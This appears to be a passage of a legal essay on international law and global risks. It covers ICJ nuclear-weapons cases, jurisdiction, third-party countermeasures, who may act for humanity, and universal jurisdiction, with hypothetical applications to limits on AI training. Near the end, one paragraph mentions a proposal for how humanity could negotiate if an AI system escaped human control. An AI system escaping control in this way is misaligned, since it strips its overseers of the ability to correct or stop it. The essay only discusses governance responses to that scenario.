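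Four of the dissenters objected in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* (Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues, 1974) that New Zealand had instead asked for a declaration that the tests were illegal. Such a declaration would have covered past tests too, and could have supported a later claim for compensation. On standing, they said the Court would first have to decide whether customary international law banned atmospheric tests, and then whether that ban gave every state a right to sue. They answered neither question, but thought Barcelona Traction made the second one arguable.

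Oddly, the majority avoided deciding whether France already owed every state a duty not to test by finding that France had just created one through its promise. A government could presumably bind itself to a limit on another dangerous technology in the same way, without a treaty. But the Court said that judges should read such promises narrowly, and a government that doesn't want to be bound can word its statements to avoid it.

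The Court did allow Australia and New Zealand to ask for a new examination if anything undermined the basis of the judgment, even though France had withdrawn from the 1928 treaty in January 1974. New Zealand tried this in 1995, when France announced a new series of underground tests. *Dissenting opinion by Judge Weeramantry* explains that New Zealand had to revive the old case because France's withdrawals prevented it from starting a new one. The Court refused by twelve votes to three, since the 1974 judgment had concerned only tests in the atmosphere.

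### The 1996 advisory opinion

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Because this was a request for an advisory opinion, the nuclear powers could not block it by withholding consent. The judges answered on 8 July 1996 in several parts, with a separate vote on each. These were the main ones:

| Finding | Vote |
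|---|---|
| No rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No treaty or custom bans it completely and universally | 11–3 |
| It would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot say whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake | 7–7, with the President's casting vote |
| States must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion | Unanimous |

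Three of the seven judges who voted against, Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma, did so because they thought any use of nuclear weapons unlawful, so the tied vote does not mean that half of the judges thought the weapons lawful. Judge Higgins voted against partly because she thought the Court should have answered the question about self-defence.

The exception concerns the survival of one state, whereas the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* begins from the fact that a nuclear war could destroy mankind. Shahabuddeen argued that a state's sovereignty cannot include the freedom to do something that might wipe out all other states and their peoples. If he was right, international law already contains a general limit on endangering humanity, which would apply to other technologies too. The argument is attractive, since a legal system made up of states can hardly permit one of them to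 destroy the rest. But the majority did not adopt it, and it applies more clearly to catastrophic acts than to small risks.

The unanimous finding on disarmament comes from Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the parties undertake to negotiate in good faith. The Court read this as a duty to achieve nuclear disarmament, not merely to hold talks. It noted that the duty formally concerns the parties to the treaty, the vast majority of states, but in its conclusion it wrote that "there exists an obligation" without naming the states bound by it. The Court did not say whether the duty also binds states outside the treaty, or to whom they would owe it. Mohammed Bedjaoui, the Court's President at the time, wrote separately that he thought the duty had become general.

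### The Marshall Islands' cases

On 24 April 2014 the Marshall Islands tried to enforce this duty by filing applications against all nine states that it said had nuclear weapons, alleging that each had failed to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. It asked the Court to order the United Kingdom, for example, to take all necessary steps within a year, including starting negotiations itself if need be. The United States had tested nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands from 1946 to 1958, when it administered them under a UN trusteeship, but the Marshall Islands did not sue for the damage from those tests.

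The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause giving the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes, so the Marshall Islands had to rely on states' general acceptances of the Court's jurisdiction. Of the nine states it sued, only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had made one. The Court's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016) records that the Marshall Islands invited the other six, China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, to consent for these cases alone. None did, and the Court never entered those cases in its list. India and Pakistan had not joined the treaty, so the claims against them had to rest on customary international law.

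The United Kingdom raised five objections. It argued that there was no dispute, that two sets of reservations excluded the case, that other nuclear powers were not parties to it, and that a judgment would have no practical effect. The Court considered only the first objection. It can decide only disputes, and a dispute exists when one state opposes another's claim. In 2016 the judges added that the evidence must show that the defendant "was aware, or could not have been unaware" of this opposition before the claimant filed the case.

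The Marshall Islands relied mainly on two public statements. In September 2013 its foreign minister urged all nuclear-weapon states to intensify their efforts towards disarmament. In February 2014, at a conference in Mexico that the United Kingdom did not attend, its delegation said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. The Court thought this accusation too general, because the delegation did not say what the United Kingdom in particular had done wrong. The judges also found that they could not infer a dispute from how the two governments had voted on UN resolutions, or from the lawsuit itself.

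According to the press release *The Court upholds the first preliminary objection to jurisdiction* (2016), the judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the President's casting vote decided it. The law firm Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* reports votes of nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases. The counts differed because Vice-President Yusuf found a dispute with the United Kingdom but not with India or Pakistan.

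The court did not decide the case on standing. Judge Crawford, who dissented, thought it now established that states can be parties to disputes about duties in which they have no specific material interest. Venzke, in *Public Interests in the International Court of Justice*, quotes this with approval but argues that the new test of awareness recreates, in another form, the obstacle that Ethiopia and Liberia met in 1966. The test makes sense for a dispute between two neighbours, who will normally have argued before they go to court, but it works badly for a small state complaining about the conduct of nine governments at once. Venzke also points out that the majority included every judge from a country with nuclear weapons. That is uncomfortable, although the majority also included judges from Japan and Italy.

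The Marshall Islands could have met the test by sending each government a letter setting out its complaint, much as The Gambia later did before suing Myanmar. But a letter also warns the defendant, and a state that has accepted the Court's jurisdiction by a general declaration can often change the declaration before the claimant files. The United Kingdom changed its declaration in February 2017, four months after it won. The declaration now excludes disputes about nuclear weapons and disarmament unless China, France, Russia and the United States have also consented and are taking part. The Marshall Islands therefore could not just send the United Kingdom a letter and sue again.

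This danger is smaller under a treaty with a compromissory clause. A party cannot normally add a reservation after joining, and withdrawal usually takes effect only after a notice period.

### Consent when the duty is owed to everyone

In Portugal's case over East Timor, the Court distinguished duties owed to all from consent to its jurisdiction. The defendant was Australia, but the missing consent was Indonesia's. Indonesia had occupied East Timor, a former Portuguese colony, since 1975. In 1989 Australia made a treaty with Indonesia to share the oil and gas under the sea between them. Portugal could not sue Indonesia, which had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so it sued Australia, which had.

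Portugal argued that Australia had itself violated the East Timorese people's right to self-determination. The Court agreed in 1995 that states owe it to the whole international community to respect this right. But it could not judge Australia without first deciding whether Indonesia had been entitled to make a treaty about East Timor. It refused, by fourteen votes to two, to decide that question without Indonesia's consent.

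The rule comes from *Monetary Gold* (1954), a case about gold belonging to Albania's national bank that German forces had taken from Rome during the war. Albania had nationalised the bank, in which Italy had an interest, and Italy wanted the gold as compensation. It sued France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which were in charge of distributing recovered gold. To decide Italy's claim, the Court would have had to rule on whether Albania had acted unlawfully, and Albania was not a party. The Court held that it could not decide a case when an absent state's legal interests would form the "very subject-matter" of the decision.

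This does not protect every defendant that acted with other states. In 1992 the Court let Nauru sue Australia over phosphate mining there, although Australia had governed Nauru jointly with New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A finding against Australia might affect the other two states, but the Court did not need to rule on those states' responsibility first.

The distinction matters for dangers that several states create together. The Marshall Islands could argue that the United Kingdom's own refusal to negotiate was a breach whatever Russia did. The United Kingdom could reply that no state can negotiate alone, so the Court would have to judge other states' conduct in order to judge its own. The Nauru case supports the Marshall Islands, at least on a claim that the United Kingdom made no effort to negotiate, but the Court did not decide this question.

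The rule is more likely to block a claim against a state accused of helping another state's breach. Germany has relied on it in Nicaragua's case about Gaza, because the Court might have to decide whether Israel committed genocide before it could find that Germany failed to prevent it. In the example of an AI system trained past a safety limit, a distant state might sue a country that had exported chips for the system. If the claim depended on the host state's breach, and the host state had not consented to the Court's jurisdiction, the Court would probably refuse to hear it.

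The Court needs a state's consent to hear a case against it, even when the case concerns a peremptory norm. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda in 2002 over its conduct during the war in eastern Congo, relying partly on the Genocide Convention. Like the Emirates, Rwanda had joined the Convention with a reservation to Article IX. The Congo argued that the reservation was void because no state may depart from the ban on genocide. In 2006 the Court accepted that the ban is peremptory but dismissed the case by fifteen votes to two, because the reservation affected only the Court's jurisdiction and not the duty not to commit genocide.

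The distinction is logical, but it lets a state accept a very grave duty and still avoid the main court that could enforce it. Five judges wrote separately that the Court might need to reconsider whether such a reservation is compatible with the purpose of the Genocide Convention. But some governments might not have joined without the option of a reservation, and they would then have owed nothing under the treaty. The Court relied on the same distinction in Sudan's case in 2025, which suggests that it will not change its position soon.

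### Which powers accept the Court's jurisdiction

More than seventy states have made general declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction, according to an October 2025 copy of the Dutch government's treaty database. Most states with nuclear weapons have not. The table also includes some other countries with large AI or computing industries.

| State | General acceptance in October 2025? | Detail |
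|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Withdrew in the 1980s, during Nicaragua's case against it |
| China | No | Disowned an earlier government's acceptance in 1972 |
| Russia | No | Has never accepted |
| France | No | Withdrew in January 1974, during the nuclear tests cases |
| Israel | No | Withdrew in 1985 |
| North Korea | No | Has never accepted |
| South Korea | No | Has never accepted |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Excludes most disputes about nuclear weapons |
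| India | Yes | Excludes disputes with Commonwealth members and disputes about hostilities or self-defence |
| Pakistan | Yes | Excludes matters of national security |
| Japan | Yes | Excludes disputes about the living resources of the sea |
| Germany | Yes | Excludes disputes about its armed forces abroad |
| Canada | Yes | Requires written notice six months before a case |

The companies that build the most capable AI systems are mainly in the United States and China. A state that objected to how either government supervised them could not rely on a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. It would need a treaty with a compromissory clause, which refers disputes to the Court, or the defendant's consent to that particular case. Such consent is rare, but France has given it in at least two cases brought by African states. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters,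 is a partial exception because its declaration excludes claims about nuclear weapons but not claims about dangerous technology in general.

A claimant also has to check its own declaration, because acceptance is reciprocal and a defendant may rely on the claimant's reservations as well as its own. Several states, including Canada and Australia, also exclude cases brought by any state that accepted the Court's jurisdiction less than twelve months before filing. The United Kingdom had the same condition in 2014, which is presumably why the Marshall Islands filed exactly one year after depositing its acceptance.

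### Enforcing a judgment

If the losing state does not comply with a judgment, Article 94 of the UN Charter lets the other party turn to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures but need not do either. Even when a judgment concerns a duty owed to all states, only the state that brought the case has this right.

A Council decision of this kind needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, are also the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. In 1986 the Court found that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua. When Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance with the judgment, eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, but the United States vetoed the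 resolution.

The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on settling it peacefully, but that rule does not mention votes to enforce a judgment. A permanent member can therefore veto enforcement of a judgment against itself or a friendly government. If Myanmar refuses to carry out the Rohingya judgment, for example, The Gambia could get it enforced only if neither China nor Russia used its veto.

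States nevertheless comply with many of the Court's judgments without any action by the Council, because open defiance harms their relations with other governments. The effect of this pressure is hard to measure. France ignored the Court's order in 1973 but ended its atmospheric tests the following year, while the cases were still pending. France said it stopped because its weapons programme had advanced far enough to continue underground.

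## Countermeasures, and bodies that could act for humanity

When no court has jurisdiction over a breach, or the losing state ignores the judgment, other governments can still apply pressure. Much of this pressure is unfriendly but lawful, which lawyers call *retorsion*. A government may, for example, cut off voluntary aid, expel diplomats or stop buying another country's goods, unless it has promised otherwise. In a countermeasure, a state breaks a duty it owes the wrongdoer, for instance by suspending a trade agreement, and justifies this by the wrongdoer's earlier breach. Injured states may take countermeasures, but the law is unsettled on whether uninjured states may.

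### Conditions on countermeasures

The International Law Commission allowed countermeasures only as a way to end a breach and obtain reparation. Articles 49 to 53 of its Articles on State Responsibility set these conditions for an injured state:

- The other state must really have broken the law. A government that misjudges this becomes a wrongdoer itself.
- The injured state must first demand compliance. It must normally also announce its measures and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.
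- The measures must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
- They must be proportionate to the injury, taking account of the gravity of the breach.
- They may not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or breach a peremptory norm.

Suppose that a treaty limits AI training and the host state lets a company exceed the limit. If uninjured parties may take countermeasures, one of them could suspend its promised tariff concessions to the host state until the training stops. It could not bomb the data centre or act merely because it expected a breach. Proportionality would be hard to judge, because the state taking countermeasures would have no injury of its own to weigh them against. That state would have to rely on the gravity of the breach, and a breach that endangers everyone might seem to justify almost any response.

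### Why Article 54 leaves the question open

The Commission's 2000 draft would have let any state take countermeasures in response to a serious breach of an essential duty owed to the international community as a whole. If several states did so, they would have had to cooperate to stay within the limits on countermeasures.

Governments gave this a cool reception, as Just Security's *Transferring Russian Assets to Compensate Ukraine* recounts. China insisted that only injured states could take countermeasures, and Japan thought the risk of abuse outweighed the benefits. Tanzania called countermeasures in general "a threat to small and weak States". Spain, Italy, Chile and Costa Rica supported the proposal. The Commission then took up a British suggestion, and the final Article 54 preserves the right of uninjured states to take "lawful measures" but leaves open whether these include countermeasures.

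Scholars still disagree about how to count these reactions. The essay *Third-party countermeasures* mainly blames strong opposition from a few influential states. Other scholars find that most governments that commented either opposed the draft or feared abuse. The two accounts are partly compatible, because many governments accepted the principle but wanted safeguards that the draft lacked.

### Syria and Russia

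In 2011 the Arab League told its members to freeze the Syrian government's assets and stop dealing with its central bank, in response to the government's attacks on its own people. The European Union partly suspended its 1977 cooperation agreement with Syria, citing violations of the principles of the UN Charter, and froze the central bank's assets in 2012. None of these governments was injured by the attacks. The suspension is particularly good evidence of countermeasures by uninjured states, because the EU stopped performing treaty obligations it owed to Syria. The EU lifted its economic sanctions in May 2025, after Assad's fall, so they proved temporary.

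The measures against Russia are much larger. Within days of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the G7 countries froze Russian central bank reserves worth, by one estimate, about 350 billion dollars. Ukraine was the injured state, but other states held the money. They needed a legal justification only if the immunity of a foreign state's property protects it from government orders as well as from courts. If it does, the freeze is unlawful unless it qualifies as a countermeasure. Otherwise, the freeze is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act.

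Confiscation would be harder to justify, because a state cannot easily undo it. For a time the EU considered using the assets to fund a loan that Ukraine would repay once Russia paid reparations. A Verfassungsblog post (2025) argues that the EU is entitled to take countermeasures because Russia's aggression is grave and the ban on aggression is owed to all. An Oxford Law Blogs post (2025) accepts that a loan could count as reversible, but only if Euroclear, the Belgian institution holding most of the money, could repay Russia on demand when sanctions end, which might be before Ukraine had repaid anything.

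In December 2025 the EU chose to lend Ukraine 90 billion euros by other means and barred all transfers of the Russian central bank's assets. The freeze had previously needed unanimous renewal every six months. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) describes the new freeze as effectively permanent and says that the assets also serve as security for the loan. If so, the measure is harder to call temporary. Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) reports that the bank has challenged the regulation in the EU's General Court. Four member states nevertheless renewed the push to use the assets in August 2026, according to Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026).

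These actions would be stronger evidence of customary law if the governments had said that the law allowed them to take countermeasures. The EU and the United States usually describe sanctions as instruments of foreign policy. The EU justified its December regulation as an emergency measure to protect its own economy, although it had also considered the countermeasures argument. A working paper for the Council of the EU examined how recent practice might have changed the custom on countermeasures. The United States avoided the issue by arguing that it was itself an injured state because it had helped pay for Ukraine's defence. This argument is weak because any state could then become an injured state by choosing to help the victim.

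Some governments have been more direct, often when discussing cyberattacks. Estonia, Poland, Ireland, Italy, Costa Rica and the Netherlands have supported a right for uninjured states to take countermeasures. France has said that collective countermeasures "are not authorised", and Canada has found too little practice to support them in cyberspace. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, concludes that there is not yet enough evidence of such a right but support is growing, which still seems the best reading. The practice also mostly concerns aggression and attacks on civilians, so it gives little help to a state objecting to a mere risk.

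States can also help an injured state carry out its own countermeasures, a possibility that *Countermeasures of others* examines. That is useful to Ukraine, but it doesn't help when a danger affects everyone equally and no state counts as injured.

### What every state must do

Article 54 covers what uninjured states may do, while Article 41 imposes duties on them when a state breaches a peremptory norm in a gross or systematic way. All other states must then cooperate to end the breach by lawful means. They must also refuse to recognise the resulting situation as lawful and must not help to maintain it.

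The International Court of Justice described such duties in 1971, after South Africa refused to leave Namibia. It said states must not make treaties with South Africa that claimed to cover Namibia, or have economic dealings that entrenched its rule there. But it added that states should still recognise acts such as the registration of births and marriages, because refusing to do so would hurt the Namibians whom non-recognition was meant to protect.

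Article 41 clearly applies to genocide, so other governments now have duties concerning Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya even if they never joined the lawsuit. Two months before the judgment, the Special Advisory Council's *Navigating the Forthcoming ICJ Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) urged Myanmar's neighbours in ASEAN to refrain from forced returns and reassess their economic ties with Myanmar. Most such steps would be retorsion, so they would not need Article 54.

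Article 41 is much less useful against a new global danger. The Court has not called even the climate duties peremptory, and a limit on a technology would probably not be peremptory either. Non-recognition also requires a situation that states can refuse to recognize, such as an annexation, and a dangerous experiment may not create one. Article 16 fits better because it makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another to break a duty that binds them both, whether or not that duty is peremptory. A country that supplied chips for an unlawful training run could be liable under it.

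### Would powerful states abuse the right?

The main objection to countermeasures by uninjured states is that every state would have the right to take them, but only a few have the economic weight to use them effectively. If the United States suspended a trade agreement with Vanuatu, the effect could be severe, but Vanuatu could do little to the United States in return. States would also choose which breaches to punish. Many governments that imposed sweeping sanctions on Russia took no comparable steps against Israel over Gaza.

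Supporters reply that countermeasures must be proportionate. That rule limits how much pressure a state may apply, but not which wrongdoers it targets, and nobody checks the measures in advance. Twenty states could each act proportionately and still do excessive damage together.

A collective decision is a better safeguard. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine by 141 votes to 5, which makes it hard to call the breach a pretext. But most of the states that voted for it imposed no sanctions, so the vote did not show that they approved of countermeasures. A court judgment is a stronger basis for acting, because a government that acts against Myanmar today does not have to rely on its own opinion that genocide took place.

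Requiring such a finding first would prevent most abuse, but it would also leave uninjured states unable to act when no court has jurisdiction and the Assembly is divided. That limit seems acceptable for most breaches, though much less so when the danger could become irreversible within months.

### Candidates to act for humanity

Collective decisions and claims to act for humanity as a whole both need a body to make them. Several candidates already have some of the necessary powers.

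| Candidate | What it may do | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|
| A single state | Protest, sue if a court has jurisdiction, perhaps take countermeasures | At most, its own people |
| UN General Assembly | Recommend action and request advisory opinions | 193 member governments |
| UN Security Council | Order sanctions or authorise force, binding all UN members | Its fifteen members' governments, five of which have a veto |
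| International Seabed Authority | License, inspect and suspend mining on the deep seabed | The parties to the Law of the Sea Convention |
| Associations and individuals | Sue in national or regional courts that accept their standing | An association's members, if it has any |

A single state can act fastest, but its commitment may last only as long as its government. A new government can try to drop the case. Another state could then file its own, but none is obliged to.

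The General Assembly cannot order a state to stop anything, but it can request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice without any state's consent. These opinions are not binding, but they can have real effects. In 2017 the Assembly asked about the Chagos Islands, which the United Kingdom had separated from Mauritius before Mauritian independence. The Court advised in 2019 that Britain must end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. In 2021 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea relied on that opinion to let Mauritius pursue a boundary case against the Maldives, even though Britain still claimed the islands and was not a party. The opinion made the British position much harder to defend, and in 2025 Britain signed a treaty recognising Mauritian sovereignty.

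UN agencies can also request opinions if the Assembly has authorised them, but only on questions within their own field. In 1996 the Court refused to answer the World Health Organization's question about the legality of using nuclear weapons. It held that the organisation could deal with the health effects of such weapons, but that the legality of their use was outside its work. The Court could refuse an agency's question about AI for the same reason.

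Of the bodies that could act for humanity, only the Security Council has general power to bind every UN member. In 2004 it used this power against a risk with no particular victim, requiring all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. It could do the same for another technology, and no uninjured state would then need countermeasures, because duties under the Charter prevail over duties under other treaties. But the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, could each veto a limit on AI.

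Only the International Seabed Authority has an express mandate of the kind that premise 2 needs. Under the Law of the Sea Convention, it acts on behalf of mankind, which holds the rights to deep-sea minerals. It can halt operations in an emergency to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. In a 2011 opinion, the sea tribunal's seabed chamber thought this mandate might also implicitly allow the Authority to claim compensation for damage. But the mandate covers one resource in one place, and governments run the Authority. It is supposed to organise mining as well as control it, so it has an interest in mining going ahead. The United States never joined, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under American law.

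### Associations in court

People can sometimes go to court themselves, without relying on a government to act for them. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. Older women are especially likely to die in heatwaves.

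The court rejected the four individual complaints. Climate change affects everyone to some degree, and the European Convention on Human Rights does not allow lawsuits in the general public interest, so the judges required individuals to show particularly intense exposure and a pressing need for protection. The association could sue without passing this test if it was lawfully established, had the defence of affected people's rights as one of its purposes, and was genuinely qualified to represent them. It won, by sixteen votes to one on the main issue.

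The association could complain of a danger that none of the four women could complain of individually. The judges reasoned that climate change is a collective problem that individuals can seldom tackle alone. This reasoning also fits a danger spread evenly over the whole population, because nobody would be affected enough more than others to sue as an individual. But the ruling was expressly about climate change, and the court has not extended it to other global risks.

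It also does not extend across borders. On the same day, the court dismissed a case that six young people in Portugal had brought against Portugal and 32 other countries. It held that the applicants were not within the jurisdiction of the other 32, even if those countries' emissions affected them. In 2021, in a case against the oil company Shell, the district court in The Hague refused to let campaign groups represent the entire world population, because climate change affects people in different places too differently for their interests to be bundled into one claim. The court let the groups sue only on behalf of present and future residents of the Netherlands.

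### Who speaks for the Rohingya

The difficulty before the Dutch court also arises between states. A claimant can have standing without representing the people concerned, who may not have chosen it and may not agree with what it asks for. Bajpai (2026), in *Standing Is Not Representation*, draws this distinction for the compensation phase of The Gambia's case. The Gambia may demand that Myanmar pay the Rohingya, but the Rohingya never voted or agreed to make it their representative.

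The distinction mattered less while the Court was deciding whether genocide had taken place, since that did not depend on what the victims wanted. It matters more for compensation, because survivors may disagree about whether money should go to individuals or to schools and clinics, and people in the camps in Bangladesh may have different priorities from those still in Rakhine. Moffett sees reparation as recognising victims as holders of rights, a view that is hard to reconcile with a procedure in which victims are not parties. The Arakan Rohingya National Organisation (2026) has asked for meaningful inclusion in political decisions as well as for reparation.

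A government that represents victims can settle their claims without consulting them, as India's did after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal. Parliament had given the government the exclusive right to represent the victims against Union Carbide, the American company whose subsidiary ran the plant. In 1989 the government settled for 470 million dollars, about a seventh of what it had first claimed. The Rohingya have some protection against this, because The Gambia cannot agree to an amount of compensation on their behalf, but it still chooses what to argue and which evidence to present. The Court could reduce this problem by asking how The Gambia consulted survivors, or by appointing experts to consult them.

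### When the represented party is everyone

The Rohingya at least have organisations that can object to what The Gambia does, and they are distinct from the state that attacked them. Humanity includes the people running the dangerous activity and many others who want it to continue. If a state sues to stop an AI project, it claims to speak for both patients who hope the system will find a cure and people who fear it will kill them. Similarly, some forty governments want to pause or ban deep-sea mining, while the Pacific island state of Nauru sponsors a mining company and hopes for income from it, and each side can say it is acting for mankind.

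Counting votes would not settle who may act for humanity. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. A worldwide referendum would be fairer to those now alive, but it would leave out future generations. It is also doubtful whether a majority may accept a risk of death on behalf of the minority.

A state can avoid much of the problem by replacing premise 2 with a claim that is easier to defend, that each state may insist on duties owed to it. If governments have agreed on a clear limit, they have already weighed the interests of those who want the activity against those of people who fear it. A state that demands compliance needs no one's mandate, because the host state owes it that compliance. This works less well for a vague duty to take reasonable care. Judges would then have to decide how much risk is reasonable, and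 they should hear from people who would lose if the activity stopped. Other governments may be able to intervene, but no one would be certain to present those people's case.

A body acting for humanity most needs a mandate when it has to bargain. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from the Centre for International Law, NUS, describes an article in which the lawyer Jon Truby considers who could legitimately speak for humanity if an AI system escaped human control. Truby proposes a UN-backed plan with a single authorised channel of communication. This would prevent governments from making contradictory offers, but whoever used the channel would also need to know what they were allowed to concede. Governments could agree on those limits in advance, while there is still time for people to object.

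## Universal jurisdiction over individuals

A national criminal court can try a foreigner without the consent of that person's government, so prosecutors can sometimes act where the International Court of Justice cannot. The national court still needs a basis for jurisdiction. *Universal jurisdiction* provides one when the crime has no link to the prosecuting state through its territory, its security, or the nationality of the suspects or victims.

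What matters is whether a link existed at the time of the crime. If a torturer later settles in Germany, the German police can arrest him, but his trial there still depends on universal jurisdiction, because the crime had nothing to do with Germany when he committed it. Crimes in Damascus can illustrate each basis of jurisdiction:

| Basis | Example |
|---|---|
| Territory | Syria tries a murder in Damascus |
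| Nationality of the accused | France tries a French citizen for a murder there |
| Nationality of the victim | France tries a Syrian for murdering a French citizen there |
| Protection of the state | Germany tries a Syrian for forging German passports there |
| Universal jurisdiction | Germany tries a Syrian for torturing other Syrians there |

### Related powers and duties

Governments still disagree about the scope of universal jurisdiction. For its 2026 session, the UN General Assembly asked a working group to discuss how the principle differs from "other related concepts", according to the United Nations' *The scope and application of the principle of universal jurisdiction* (2026).

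Universal jurisdiction is closely related to a treaty duty to extradite or prosecute, like the one Senegal breached in Habré's case. Universal jurisdiction is a power that a state may choose not to use, but the Convention against Torture required Senegal to prosecute Habré or extradite him. The Convention also requires each party to give its courts jurisdiction over suspected torturers on its territory, so that prosecutors can act even when the torture took place abroad.

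The parties to a treaty agree to this jurisdiction among themselves, whereas universal jurisdiction under customary law can reach nationals of states that never joined the treaty. In 2002 three judges of the International Court of Justice, Rosalyn Higgins, Pieter Kooijmans and Thomas Buergenthal, described treaty-based jurisdiction as really "an obligatory territorial jurisdiction over persons", because it depends on where the suspect is.

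The International Criminal Court does not have universal jurisdiction. It is a treaty court with 125 member states, as its president, Akane (2026), explained in *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*. It can normally try a crime only if it took place on the territory of a state that accepts the Court's jurisdiction, or if the accused is a national of such a state. The Security Council can remove this limit by referring a situation to the Court, as it did for Darfur in 2005. Myanmar is not a member, but the Court can investigate the deportation of the Rohingya because part of that crime took place in Bangladesh, which is a member.

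Universal jurisdiction also does not allow a state to make arrests abroad. Germany may make torture in Damascus a crime under German law, but its police may not arrest the torturer there without Syria's consent. In the *Lotus* case in 1927, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice stated the general rule that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. A prosecutor whose suspect lives abroad must therefore seek extradition or wait for him to travel.

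### Why any state may punish

Piracy is the oldest example. A state that seizes a pirate ship on the high seas may try the crew in its own courts, whatever their nationality. Even the power to arrest is universal for piracy, because the high seas are outside every state's territory. Lawyers who defend universal jurisdiction over torture or genocide often argue from this precedent that torturers, like pirates, are *hostes humani generis*, enemies of all mankind.

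Piracy happens on the high seas, outside any state's territory, which explains well why any state could try pirates. That reasoning does not extend to modern crimes such as torture and genocide, which nearly always happen inside a state, often on the orders of its government. The analogy between piracy and these crimes therefore has to depend on how wicked piracy is.

Eugene Kontorovich, an American law professor, attacked the analogy on this point in "The Piracy Analogy" (2004). He argued that piracy was subject to universal jurisdiction for practical reasons, not because it was exceptionally heinous. In his view, states agreed on a narrow definition of piracy, pirates threatened many countries' trade and were hard to catch, and no government backed them. For centuries, governments licensed private ships, called privateers, to do to enemy merchants much the same things that pirates did.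 A privateer with a valid licence was not a criminal, and the law treated piracy more or less as robbery at sea. Crimes that people thought at least as bad, including murder, were not subject to universal jurisdiction.

The point about privateers is weaker than it looks. The law lets a soldier kill in battle and punishes a civilian for a similar killing, yet murder is still heinous. The more important point is that universal jurisdiction over pirates was easy to accept because no government backed them, whereas a trial for genocide usually implicates another state.

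States also rarely used the power. Kontorovich and Steven Art found in 2010 that states had relied on universal jurisdiction in fewer than 2% of clear cases of piracy between 1998 and 2009. Universal jurisdiction over atrocities therefore needs its own justification. These points do not make it unlawful, because states can create a new rule without a good historical analogy.

Most defenders of universal jurisdiction appeal to the gravity of the crimes, but gravity is a better guide to how severely to punish someone than to who may punish them. A man who poisons twenty people in a Peruvian village commits a terrible crime, but nobody thinks that Norway may therefore try him. Aggression is also a difficulty, because the Nuremberg judges called it the supreme international crime, yet few states claim universal jurisdiction over it, partly because their courts would first have to find that another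 state had acted unlawfully. Renzo's theory of accountability connects gravity with authority by making some wrongdoers answerable to all human beings, but the Peruvian poisoner would be among them.

Another argument treats the prosecuting state as an agent of the international community, which has made these acts crimes but has few courts of its own. The objection is that nobody appointed any state to act for humanity. Treaties can meet this objection among their parties. The 1949 Geneva Conventions, which every generally recognised state has joined, require each party to search for people suspected of the gravest war crimes and try them or hand them over, whatever their nationality. Outside such treaties, the comparison with an agent is loose. If Belgium acted for everyone, an acquittal there should prevent a second trial in Spain, but general international law has no such rule.

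The argument from safe havens is more modest. A state that shelters a torturer helps him escape justice, and it has its own reasons to refuse him shelter, particularly if some of his victims have fled to the same country. This explains why the trial should take place where the suspect is. It does not justify a warrant for someone who has never entered the country, or explain why only certain crimes should qualify, since ordinary murderers can hide abroad too. German law lets courts try some foreigners for ordinary crimes committed abroad if they are in Germany and cannot be extradited.

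The case for universal jurisdiction is strongest when it rests on both the gravity of the crime and the need to deny suspects a safe haven. Some crimes are serious enough to override the home state's wish to deal with them itself or to ignore them, and a country where the suspect is present has good reason to act. This justifies a narrower power than some campaigners want, because a country could use it only when the suspect is there.

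### The Eichmann judgments

Israeli agents kidnapped Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in May 1960 and flew him to Israel. This violated Argentina's sovereignty, and the UN Security Council asked Israel to make appropriate reparation. The two governments settled their dispute that August. The Israeli courts held that they had jurisdiction to try Eichmann for his crimes whether or not his capture was lawful.

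Israel's jurisdiction over Eichmann was hard to establish because the state did not exist until 1948. The murders had not taken place on its territory, and neither Eichmann nor his victims had been its nationals at the time. In December 1961, the District Court of Jerusalem held that Israel could try him on two grounds. The first was that his crimes were crimes under the law of nations, which any state could punish. The second was that they were an attempt to destroy the Jewish people, whose connection with Israel gave it a particular right to punish them. This second ground drew on two bases for jurisdiction, the victim's nationality and the protection of the state, but stretched both to cover people murdered before the state existed.

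Eichmann's lawyer pointed to Article VI of the Genocide Convention, which mentions trials only in the country where the genocide took place or before an international court. The judges replied that the article imposes a minimum duty and does not take away powers that other states have under customary international law.

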